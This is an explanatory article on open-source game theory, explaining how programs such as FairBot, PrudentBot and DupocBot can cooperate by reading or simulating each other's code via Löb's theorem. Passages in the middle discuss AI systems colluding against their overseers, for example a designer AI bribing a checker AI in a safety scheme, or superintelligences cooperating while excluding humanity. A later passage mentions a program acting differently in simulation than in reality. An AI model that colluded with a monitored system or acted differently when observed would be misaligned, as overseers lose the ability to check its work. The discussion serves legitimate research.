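# Could advanced AI systems model, simulate or read one another well enough to cooperate?

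## What does it mean for AI systems to cooperate by reading one another?

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate in a way that people cannot. Each system would inspect the other's code, or run a copy of it, to check in advance whether the other will keep an agreement. People and companies rely on courts, reputation or the prospect of meeting again. Two programs with access to each other's code might need none of these, because a program's code and input determine what it does, or at least the probability of each thing it might do. Game theorists call the study of such interactions open-source game theory. It is part of cooperative AI, a research field about how AI systems with different goals can reach outcomes that suit all of them.

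Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, hope that AI agents could avoid disastrous conflicts by reading one another, though they add that nobody should want the pricing algorithms of rival firms to cooperate. Others fear that AI systems assigned by humans to monitor one another would collude.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

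| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is an outcome where only one player cooperates, because that player could move from −1 to 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves both players two points worse off than mutual cooperation would. Randomising does not create another equilibrium, because any probability of cooperating lowers a player's expected score.

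Conitzer and Oesterheld give a version in which two charitable funds, managed by AI systems, each have a final $10,000 to allocate. Both funds value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Each fund gets 40,000 units if both give to the climate and 30,000 if both clean their own streets. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. The payoffs are in the same order as in the table, so both funds clean their own streets, though both would prefer that they had both given to the climate.

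Many game theorists explain real-world cooperation by repetition. A player who expects to meet the same partner again has a reason not to cheat today. Reading the other player would be most useful when that reason is missing, as it is for the funds, which are spending their last $10,000, and in a nuclear war, which Conitzer and Oesterheld remark is fought only once.

Suppose that agent A can reliably see what agent B has decided before A has to act. This doesn't give A a reason to cooperate, because if B has cooperated, A still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Now suppose that A runs on a fixed rule, "do whatever B has decided to do", and that B can see the rule. The agents now either both cooperate, which gives B 2, or both defect, which gives B 0, so even a perfectly selfish B cooperates. For this to work, B needs to see how A's choice depends on B's own, and to be sure that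 the rule will still be running when A moves, because at that moment A would gain a point by dropping it.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of cooperating through knowledge of the other player predates any AI system that could act on it. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should expect to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) opens with his argument. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) recounts how R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 both showed that, when players submit programs to play for them, a very short program is enough for cooperation. It cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and if one submits anything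 else, the other's program defects.

The philosopher Peter Danielson applied the idea to ethics in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote players as small computer programs that could examine one another's principles, and favoured one that cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. This program takes advantage of players who cooperate unconditionally. Ariel Rubinstein, in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Moshe Tennenholtz, in the 2004 paper "Program equilibrium", then generalised the identical-program trick. Both described a program game, in which each player submits a program that takes the other's program as input and then chooses an action, and worked out which payoffs such programs can sustain.

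Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect against each other if their code differs at all. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the AI managers of the two funds would probably have different code, if only because each contains material about its own fund's causes. More recently, researchers have looked for programs that can recognise a cooperator whose code differs from their own.

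### Reading, simulating and predicting

An AI system can learn what another will do through three channels, which demand different things of it.

Reading means inspecting another system's code or weights to work out how it will behave, without necessarily running it. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine that both funds use open-source AI, perhaps because donors insist on transparency or because the funds want outsiders to find bugs. Fund 1's manager could then search the code of Fund 2's manager for the conditions under which it gives to the climate. This might mean following a few branches in a conventional program, but with a neural network it means working from the weights, the billions of unlabelled numbers that training has produced.

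Simulating another agent means running a copy of it. For example, a purchasing agent that has the weights of a supplier's sales agent could run a private copy, present the offer it is about to make and see how the copy responds. It doesn't need to understand the weights, but it does need enough computing power to run them and a faithful reproduction of the situation. Oesterheld analyses a program that usually runs its opponent and copies the result, but occasionally cooperates without running the simulation. Simulation is harder when the supplier's agent is also simulating the purchasing agent.

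Predicting another agent does not require access to its code. Two people might send instances of the same commercial assistant to bargain for them. Neither instance can see inside the other, but each knows that the other had the same training and can guess that they will probably choose alike. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own choice as evidence about its near-copy's choice and recommends cooperating. Under causal decision theory, the table still favours defection because the agent's choice does not cause the other's. The first two channels can avoid this dispute if one program's action depends on what it finds in the other.

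An AI system can also combine these channels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, has suggested how a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could do this. It could simulate a range of minds that the other party might plausibly have, and cooperate if enough of them would. It would be using the simulations to predict what the other party will do, and the prediction's accuracy would depend on how well the simulated minds represent the real one.

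### The argument as a chain of premises

Few of the people who expect this kind of cooperation set the argument out in full. It seems to need all of the following:

1. Each agent has access to the other: to its code or weights, or at least to enough about its type and record for a good forecast.
2. What the agent sees is authentic, so that the program on view is the program that will act.
3. The agent can work out how the other will behave in this situation, and can do so before it has to move.
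4. The mutual dependence has a stable answer. A's choice depends on B's, which depends on A's, and this regress has to come to rest, and to come to rest on cooperation.
5. Both sides are willing to be seen, although the same view might expose secrets or weaknesses.
6. Both sides then make their own cooperation conditional on what they have learned.

The mathematical literature deals mainly with whether the regress of two programs reading each other has a stable answer. The rules of a program game give each program access to the other and guarantee that the submitted programs are the ones that run, so access, authenticity and willingness are assumed. A theorem that two programs cooperate under those rules therefore addresses the regress, but it gives no estimate of how often two AI systems will be in a similar position.

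Greater intelligence clearly helps an agent work out another system's behaviour, at least when that system is not growing more complicated at the same pace. It is much less clear that greater intelligence helps with judging authenticity, because more intelligent agents are also better at making fakes.

### Who expects it and who doubts it

Yudkowsky has made the boldest case. *AI cooperation in practice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an early form of it, his rule for programs that know each other's source code: cooperate if and only if you expect the other to cooperate if and only if you do. By 2022 he was arguing that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, the natural equilibrium would be for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because humans cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems. His example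 was a safety scheme in which one AI checks another's designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could bind itself to share half the universe with any checker that approves the designs, and a checker able to verify that commitment would accept.

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, objected that dismissing otherwise promising safety schemes on such grounds requires something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not offer one. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a defector, and that weaker systems, like those current training methods produce, might well fail to cooperate. His claim is a forecast about minds well beyond the human level, based on how much they would gain from cooperating and how ingenious they would be, so a weaker system's failure to cooperate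 would not refute it.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, reached a similar forecast by comparing two AIs with two corporations that can either trade or merge. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss deals because each side knows things that the other does not. Merging avoids much of this, but the merged corporation then has to make sure its managers and staff serve its interests. AIs could merge without that problem by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and transferring everything they own to it. Each would only have to watch the new system being built, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Dai, one of the earliest advocates of easy cooperation between AIs, thus already regarded authenticity as the hard part and proposed merging as a way around it. The proposal has a gap, because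 an agent that held back some of its resources would continue to exist as a rival to the successor.

Dai later described two consequences in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. AIs that can merge don't need laws to prevent conflict among themselves, so humans should not count on such laws to protect them. An AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that does not, which would put the safer design at a competitive disadvantage.

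Academic writers claim less. Conitzer and Oesterheld include code-reading among the methods that sound far-fetched for humans but may fit AI well, though they also say that the theory avoids the question of how an agent should itself learn or reason. It assumes that rational designers choose the programs. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list mutual simulation and transparency as a direction for research on commitment and trust, and so as something still to be developed. Stefan Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) warns against leaving AI systems to prevent bargaining failures themselves. It argues that bargaining between them could fail catastrophically even if each served its owners faithfully, and that developers are better placed to prevent this than the systems are.

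After a public debate with Yudkowsky in August 2023, George Hotz, an engineer and hacker who writes as geohot, denied that AI systems could cooperate this way. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he wrote that he was "99% sure this is impossible" for two complex systems in the real world with limited time. Hotz accepted that MIRI's researchers had shown cooperation for "modal agents", restricted programs whose choices depend on what they can prove about each other. But he saw no way for practical AI systems to prove such things, because they would remain inscrutable matrices of weights. He also wrote that source code is the last thing to give someone across a negotiating table.

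The objection that no method can analyse every possible program is the easiest to answer, because an agent only has to analyse its partner's program, and a partner who wants the deal has a reason to make that easy. The objections about time, weights and willingness are harder. Joey Marcellino raised the one about weights separately on LessWrong, arguing that if the "source code" is a neural network, it is not clear that anyone could compute the required proofs. Two people who exchanged brain scans to settle a bargain would be in much the same position, with all the relevant information but no way to predict each other from it. The two replies to this objection both rely on systems that nobody can examine yet. Marcellino was told that superintelligences deep into a period of rapid self-improvement may no longer be neural networks. Yudkowsky said something similar in the debate, adding that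 almost anything looks like an inscrutable matrix to a human.

Alternatively, each AI could keep its own workings private and submit, instead of its weights, a short, legible program to negotiate on its behalf. The two programs would be simple enough to reason about each other, which would largely answer the objections that weights are inscrutable and that sharing them gives away secrets. But the AIs themselves would still control the money, the factories or the weapons, so each would need some reason to believe that the other will carry out whatever its program agrees to.

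## How can a program cooperate safely after reading another program's code?

A player who hands a decision to a program wants it to cooperate with opponents that will cooperate back, but never to earn the −1 that goes to a lone cooperator. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. A program that always defects is unexploitable, but it gives up mutual cooperation. Doing better is hard because the opponent may also be checking whether the program will cooperate, so each program's choice depends on the other's.

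### Program games and program equilibria

In a program game, the players submit programs from an agreed set. Write run(p, q) for the action that program p chooses after reading program q. If the players submit p and q, the first plays run(p, q), the second plays run(q, p), and the payoff table gives their scores, U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q). Every program in the set has to halt whatever opponent it reads, because otherwise some scores would be undefined. A pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if, for all programs p and q in the set,

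U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) and U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q).

This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Two programs that always defect are also a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching programs when the opponent defects whatever code it reads.

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) proves that mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium. The proof uses the identical-program trick. The program, which Barasz and colleagues named CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets 0 at best. CliqueBot also can't be exploited, because the only program it cooperates with is its copy, which cooperates in return.

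The trick works for other agreements too. Tennenholtz has all players submit the same program, which carries out an agreed plan if the texts match and otherwise punishes whoever submitted something different. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst punishment holds a player to 0, so program equilibrium allows any plan that gives both players an average of at least 0, whether fair or lopsided. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates on the toss of a coin. Their average scores are 0.5 and 2.5, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

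Two versions of CliqueBot won't cooperate if their code differs at all, even if the difference has no effect on what they do. If one player adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips, both programs defect and both players get 0. The same happens if two teams write CliqueBot in different programming languages. A designer could give the program a list of acceptable texts, but the list would cover only opponents that somebody had thought of in advance, and each of those would also have to accept the new program.

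### FairBot, PrudentBot and Löb's theorem

Programs with different code can take the same action, so a proof-based program looks for a proof about what the other program will do. It uses a formal system, a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check whether a string of symbols is a valid proof. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode any program or proof as a number, so a claim about what a program will do becomes a claim about numbers. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that the two programs can therefore be written in different programming languages.

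The simplest program of this kind in the paper by Barasz and colleagues is FairBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. What it does against a copy of itself isn't obvious. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, because the statement each copy tries to prove would be true in the first case and false in the second. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that the copies cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

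Löb's theorem says that Peano Arithmetic can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true" only for claims it can already prove, even though its proofs are reliable. For example, proving "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" would amount to proving that 0 = 1 has no proof, and so that Peano Arithmetic contains no contradiction. Kurt Gödel had already shown that the system cannot prove this about itself unless it does contain one.

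The theorem also lets us prove a claim by proving that the claim would be true if it had a proof. This rarely helps, because proving something about prime numbers, for example, doesn't change the primes. But FairBot acts on proofs, so a proof that it will cooperate can cause it to cooperate.

For two versions of FairBot, let A be the claim that version 1 cooperates with version 2, and B the claim that version 2 cooperates with version 1. Because of how the programs are written, a proof of A would make B true and a proof of B would make A true. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so it would make both true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "A and B". Each version therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

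This argument doesn't require the two programs to have identical source code. One can contain an extra comment or be written in a different programming language. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything provable in some common system that is strong enough for the argument.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have defected and gotten 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and propose PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator also cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. PrudentBot needs this test against a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this type that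 never considers third parties cannot achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for its second test. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that Peano Arithmetic has no such proof requires assuming that it is consistent, which it cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic with its own consistency added as an axiom. It then cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and still cannot be exploited.

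The table gives each program's action and payoff against four opponents, assuming no limit on the length of proofs.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Exact copy | Copy with a changed comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | defects, 3 | defects, 0 | cooperates, 2 | defects, 0 |
| **FairBot** | cooperates, 2 | defects, 0 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | defects, 3 | defects, 0 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 |

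### DupocBot against itself

Nobody could run FairBot exactly as described. Against DefectBot, it would have to establish that no proof exists among infinitely many candidates, so a simple search would never end. Barasz and colleagues expected versions with a limit on proof length to behave the same way. Critch (2016) proved the theorem this requires, a form of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

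The resulting program is DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks whether any string of at most k symbols is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k). There are finitely many such strings, so the program always halts, cooperating if it finds a proof and defecting if it doesn't.

When DupocBot(k) plays against a copy of itself, it cooperates only if it first finds a proof, within k symbols, that DupocBot(k) cooperates. This is the regress in its simplest form. Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that it would find no proof and defect.

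Critch and colleagues show that three lines of reasoning that can lead people to that guess are misleading. Some people try to reason from k down to smaller values, as they would with a repeated game, but the players meet only once and no smaller k is involved. Others decide that both answers are possible, but a deterministic program that halts must return one of them. Most often, people imagine that the proof must show that DupocBot proves that DupocBot proves, and so on without end, and so could never fit within k symbols.

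The copies cooperate once k is large enough. Critch's bounded theorem concerns a claim p(k) that depends on a number k, in this case the claim that DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself. The theorem applies if the formal system can prove, for all k above some value, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. It concludes that, for all k above some possibly higher value, p(k) does have a proof of at most k symbols. DupocBot meets the condition because its search would find any proof that short, and it would then cooperate.

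The proof of the theorem avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. Here the sentence, called Ψ, is "If Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, then DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself", where g is chosen to be far smaller than k.

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols. The formal system can verify that proof, which gives it a second proof, this time of the statement "Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols". Ψ and this statement together imply that DupocBot cooperates with itself, so the system can prove that DupocBot cooperates.
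2. The combined proof is longer than g. But if g is small enough compared with k, it still fits within k symbols. DupocBot's search would find it, and DupocBot would cooperate.
3. Hence, if Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, DupocBot cooperates with itself. This is exactly the content of Ψ, so the reasoning so far is a proof of Ψ.
4. That proof is the same for every k, except that it has to write k down, and even a budget of a billion symbols takes only ten digits to write. For large enough k, the proof of Ψ therefore fits within g symbols. What was only a supposition at the start is now a fact, so a proof that DupocBot cooperates exists within k symbols. Both copies find it and cooperate.

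The budget has to be large because the fixed part of the argument uses up part of it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) rebuild the result for a fully specified formal system. They show that a sufficient budget exists but do not calculate it, so the theorem does not establish whether a practical budget would be enough.

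Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The same argument shows that two copies of CupodBot find such a proof and defect. In both cases, the programs take the action that their code makes conditional on a proof.

A shorter proof of this kind of cooperation also generalises to groups. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a post built on a lemma by James Payor, describes its proofs as roughly a third as long or complex as those that use Löb's theorem. A companion post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma in terms of trust. Call a group trustworthy if a proof that it will cooperate would guarantee that it does. Suppose that the members will all cooperate if they can prove that the group is trustworthy. A group that cooperates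 is trustworthy by definition, so a proof that the group cooperates can be turned into a proof that it is trustworthy, which would lead the members to cooperate. A proof of cooperation would therefore guarantee cooperation, so the group is trustworthy. Since this reasoning itself proves that the group is trustworthy, the members cooperate. The argument doesn't need a special sentence like Ψ.

### Why nobody can exploit DupocBot

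DupocBot(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent cooperates with it. If its formal system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true, DupocBot therefore never cooperates with an opponent that defects, whatever the value of k and however convoluted the opponent's code. A smaller k only makes DupocBot more likely to defect. With k = 10, it defects even against a program that always cooperates, because the sentence it needs to prove is longer than ten symbols.

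It also follows that two copies of DupocBot with a large enough budget are in equilibrium. Each player gets 2. If one player switches to a program that defects, DupocBot will defect against it and that player will get 0. A player who switches to a program that cooperates cannot get more than 2.

Whether DupocBot cooperates with another program depends partly on how easy that program is to analyse. Critch and colleagues report that, roughly speaking, it cooperates with any program that always cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. One example is CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. CIMCIC cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot. However, DupocBot will defect even against an opponent that would cooperate if the opponent's code is too complicated for a proof of this to fit within the budget. A designer who wants DupocBot's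 cooperation therefore has a reason to write code that is easy to analyse.

Many AI systems act partly at random, and the theory can allow for this. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 90% when q is 0.95. The protection also becomes probabilistic, since up to 5% of the time such a program can cooperate while its opponent defects.

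All of this assumes, as program games do, that the text DupocBot reads is the program that will act.

### What a failed search leaves open

Proof-based programs have difficulty with an opponent that cooperates only because its search for something failed. To predict such an opponent, a program has to prove that the search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of this kind may have to be longer than the search's budget.

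Their example is AntiBot, a program built to contradict itself. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A sound proof system cannot prove something false, so no such proof exists. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.

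This means that AntiBot defects against itself, although no proof of at most k symbols shows it. A certificate that AntiBot's search failed would be a proof that AntiBot falls back on defecting. AntiBot looked for such a proof of at most k symbols and found none, so the certificate must exceed the budget. For any particular k, the formal system can still prove that the search fails, because only finitely many strings need checking, but the proof may be too long for another program with the same budget to find.

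This can affect programs that are not designed to be paradoxical. Duclaux and colleagues consider CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot, the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot could safely cooperate too, but it must first prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and both programs have the same budget. If the proof fits within DupocBot's budget, both programs cooperate and score 2. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and scores 3, while CupodTrollBot cooperates and scores −1.

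Whether the certificate fits depends on what Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. For each particular n, a sound system can prove the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". The problem is whether it can do so in about n symbols. From a contradiction, the system could prove any sentence in a few more lines, so every search with enough room would succeed. A proof that some search fails is therefore nearly a proof that the system has no short contradiction.

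Logicians know only part of the answer, which *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews. Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that a system needs at least n^ε symbols to prove that it has no contradiction provable in n symbols or fewer, for some positive ε that depends on the system. Later work showed that for many systems, including Peano Arithmetic, the length of the shortest proof grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The argument for the lower bound uses the sentence "I have no proof of at most n symbols", which is true but has only longer proofs, much like the claim that AntiBot defects. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's theorem from Friedman's bound. If a system could prove its consistency for all lengths at once, it could prove each individual case in roughly as many symbols as n has digits,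 which for large n is fewer than the bound allows.

Duclaux and colleagues analyze all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with its own copy. They settle 69 pairings and show that the other nine depend on the bounded consistency problem. For those nine, they report the outcome assuming that the certificates do not fit. They also repeat their analysis of the main set of programs assuming that the certificates do fit.

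PrudentBot is one of the programs affected. Its second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and for a proof-based opponent this again means proving that a search fails. Barasz and colleagues could move that test to a stronger proof system, but a single budget for everything rules this out. Duclaux and colleagues find that two bounded PrudentBots cooperate if the certificates fit within the budget and defect if they don't. The same is true when PrudentBot plays DupocBot. A much larger budget for the second test may restore the original result, since the known proofs of consistency grow only as a power of n, but Duclaux and colleagues give both tests the same limit.

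None of this makes DupocBot less safe, because a missing certificate can only lead it to defect. It may then miss out on cooperation that both sides would have wanted.

### Checking the theory by machine

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand. For instance, Critch and colleagues stated that a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues show that with a large enough budget DIMCID defects against everyone. If DIMCID proved that conditional, it would defect, and the conditional would then be true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. Since a proof of the conditional would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, whoever the opponent is.

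They checked this and their other results in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. The project has about 159,000 lines of code and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Who wrote a proof matters little once Lean has checked it, but a sceptical reader still has to confirm that ten definitions mean what they should.

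About 96,000 of the lines prove that the formal system can verify its own proofs without the verification becoming too long. The first step of the argument about Ψ relies on this fact. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of the verification grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the proof. This is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are far shorter than k. The result that two DupocBots cooperate therefore no longer depends on an assumption about how efficient the proof system is.

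The Lean proofs show what the programs would do, without running them. DupocBot's search is finite, but the number of strings it may have to check grows exponentially with the budget. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10^1000 strings of a thousand symbols. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, accordingly describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept.

Critch and colleagues think a practical version is possible. Their theorem doesn't depend on the order in which DupocBot tries the strings. If the proof that two DupocBots cooperate came first on the list, both would find it in a fraction of a second. A player could also send a proof along with its code, so that the other side would only have to check it. But the details of the proof depend on how each program is written, so a proof prepared in advance works only with opponents whose design somebody anticipated.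 CliqueBot has the same limitation. Search methods that adapt to the opponent would work with a wider range of designs but take longer. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with such a search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they leave open how far the two programs could differ before the search became too slow. Their question concerns programs a few lines long, and proving anything comparable about the weights of a large neural network is much harder.

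## What happens when two programs simulate each other?

A program that cannot prove anything about its opponent may still be able to run it, even if the opponent is a large neural network. Duclaux and colleagues remark that a completed run amounts to a proof of what the opponent does. But the run may never finish if the opponent is running simulations too.

### The simulation loop

The most obvious program of this kind has two lines. Call it Copycat.

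1. Run the opponent's program, with Copycat as its opponent.
2. Take whatever action that run returns.

Copycat cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. If only one player submits Copycat and the other knows this, the other player's best reply is to cooperate.

If both players submit Copycat, the programs simulate each other forever. Call the two copies A and B. Line 1 of A starts a run of B, line 1 of that run starts a new run of A, and so on. Each run needs the next one to return an action before it can move on to line 2, so none of them ever gets there. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with the code, but the computation never produces either. DupocBot avoids this loop because proving something about a program doesn't require running it step by step.

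A time limit stops the loop, but it doesn't produce safe cooperation. Suppose A and B each abandon a simulation after ten seconds and then take a default action. The real A started its clock before any of the simulated programs did, so it times out first. The same happens to the real B, and neither gets any information about the other. If the default is to defect, both get 0. If the default is to cooperate, both get 2, but then a player could switch to a program that idles for eleven seconds and defects. Copycat would time out and cooperate, and that player would get 3.

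If the limits differ, the program with the shorter limit determines the outcome. Suppose A's limit is ten seconds and B's is one. A's simulation of B times out after about a second and returns B's default action, which A copies. The real B also times out after a second and takes the same action. If B's default is to defect, both programs defect.

### Cooperating at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program, ε-grounded FairBot, that uses chance to end the chain of simulations. The program's designer chooses ε, a small probability.

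1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program, with ε-grounded FairBot as its opponent, and copy its action.

Suppose two copies of this program meet and ε is 0.01. The real A will probably go to line 2 and run B, which will probably run A, and so on. But each new run has a 1% chance of stopping at line 1 and cooperating, so eventually one does. The run that was waiting for it copies that action, as does each earlier run, all the way back to the real A. Both players therefore always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

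To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose that the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability c against ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot then cooperates with probability f = ε + (1 − ε)c, either outright or by copying. The payoffs used here are the same as if cooperating cost a player 1 point and gave the other player 3. The other player's average score is therefore

3f − c = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

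If ε is less than 2/3, this score rises with c, so the best reply is to always cooperate, which scores 2. A program that always defects scores 3ε, or 0.03 when ε is 0.01. When ε is exactly 2/3, every reply scores 2, and when ε is higher, always defecting scores best.

In exchange, FairBot cooperates with defectors with probability ε, so it averages −ε against them (−0.01 in the example) and is slightly exploitable. It also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, forgoing the extra point that PrudentBot would take. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Filan called this "pretty sad". Oesterheld was less sure. A strategic opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that exploits the unconditional cooperator would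 then lose the second program's cooperation. But Oesterheld would still try to exploit unconditional cooperators in a tournament, where many of them would just be badly written entries.

The length of the chain also depends on ε. Let E be the average number of program runs that one player's decision takes, including the run of the real program. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts a further chain of the same average length. So E = 1 + (1 − ε)E, which gives E = 1/ε. When ε is 0.01, a decision takes 100 runs on average, and about one decision in twenty takes more than 300. Raising ε to 0.1 cuts the average to ten runs, but FairBot then loses 0.1 points on average to a program that always defects. Even ten runs may be too many if each one means running a large AI system on a hard problem.

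Filan objected that most of this work is wasted, since the programs go back and forth until chance stops them. Oesterheld agreed and suggested using software to analyse the two programs before running them. The software could detect that each run except the last returns the next run's answer, and that the last always cooperates. It could then return "cooperate" immediately. This saves time only when the software can recognise the opponent's structure, so it reintroduces some of the work of reading programs.

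The two programs don't have to be identical. In a later note, Oesterheld shows that they can use different values of ε, and that one can even be plain Copycat, because random stops in one program are enough to end the chain. FairBot also cooperates with DupocBot. It is easy to prove from FairBot's code that it will cooperate if DupocBot does, and Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The two therefore cooperate only if PrudentBot's designer has made it tolerate these rare exceptions.

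FairBot needs an exact copy of the opponent's program to run, and each run needs fresh random numbers. If the simulations reused the real program's number and that number were 0.62, every run would draw 0.62 and none would stop at line 1. The programs would simulate each other forever 99% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the opponent's program cooperates as often in reality as in a simulation. A program that could tell the difference would cooperate in every simulation and defect in reality, collecting 3 while FairBot got −1.

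### More than two players

With three players, a program would run both of the others before deciding. Each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, which averages 1.98 new runs when ε is 0.01. The average number of runs exceeds 900 ten levels down.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such a process may never end. A run halts if it stops at once, which has probability ε, or if it starts two simulations and both halt. The probability h that it halts therefore satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and h is the smaller one when ε is below 1/2. When ε is 0.01, the programs have only about a 1% chance of reaching a decision. Raising ε above 1/2 would fix this, but the programs would then usually cooperate without simulating any other program.

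In some games, a program needs to simulate only one other player, chosen at random. This works in a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives everyone 1 point and each defector keeps 2. Defecting hurts every other player, so a program that detects a defection can respond by defecting without identifying who defected first.

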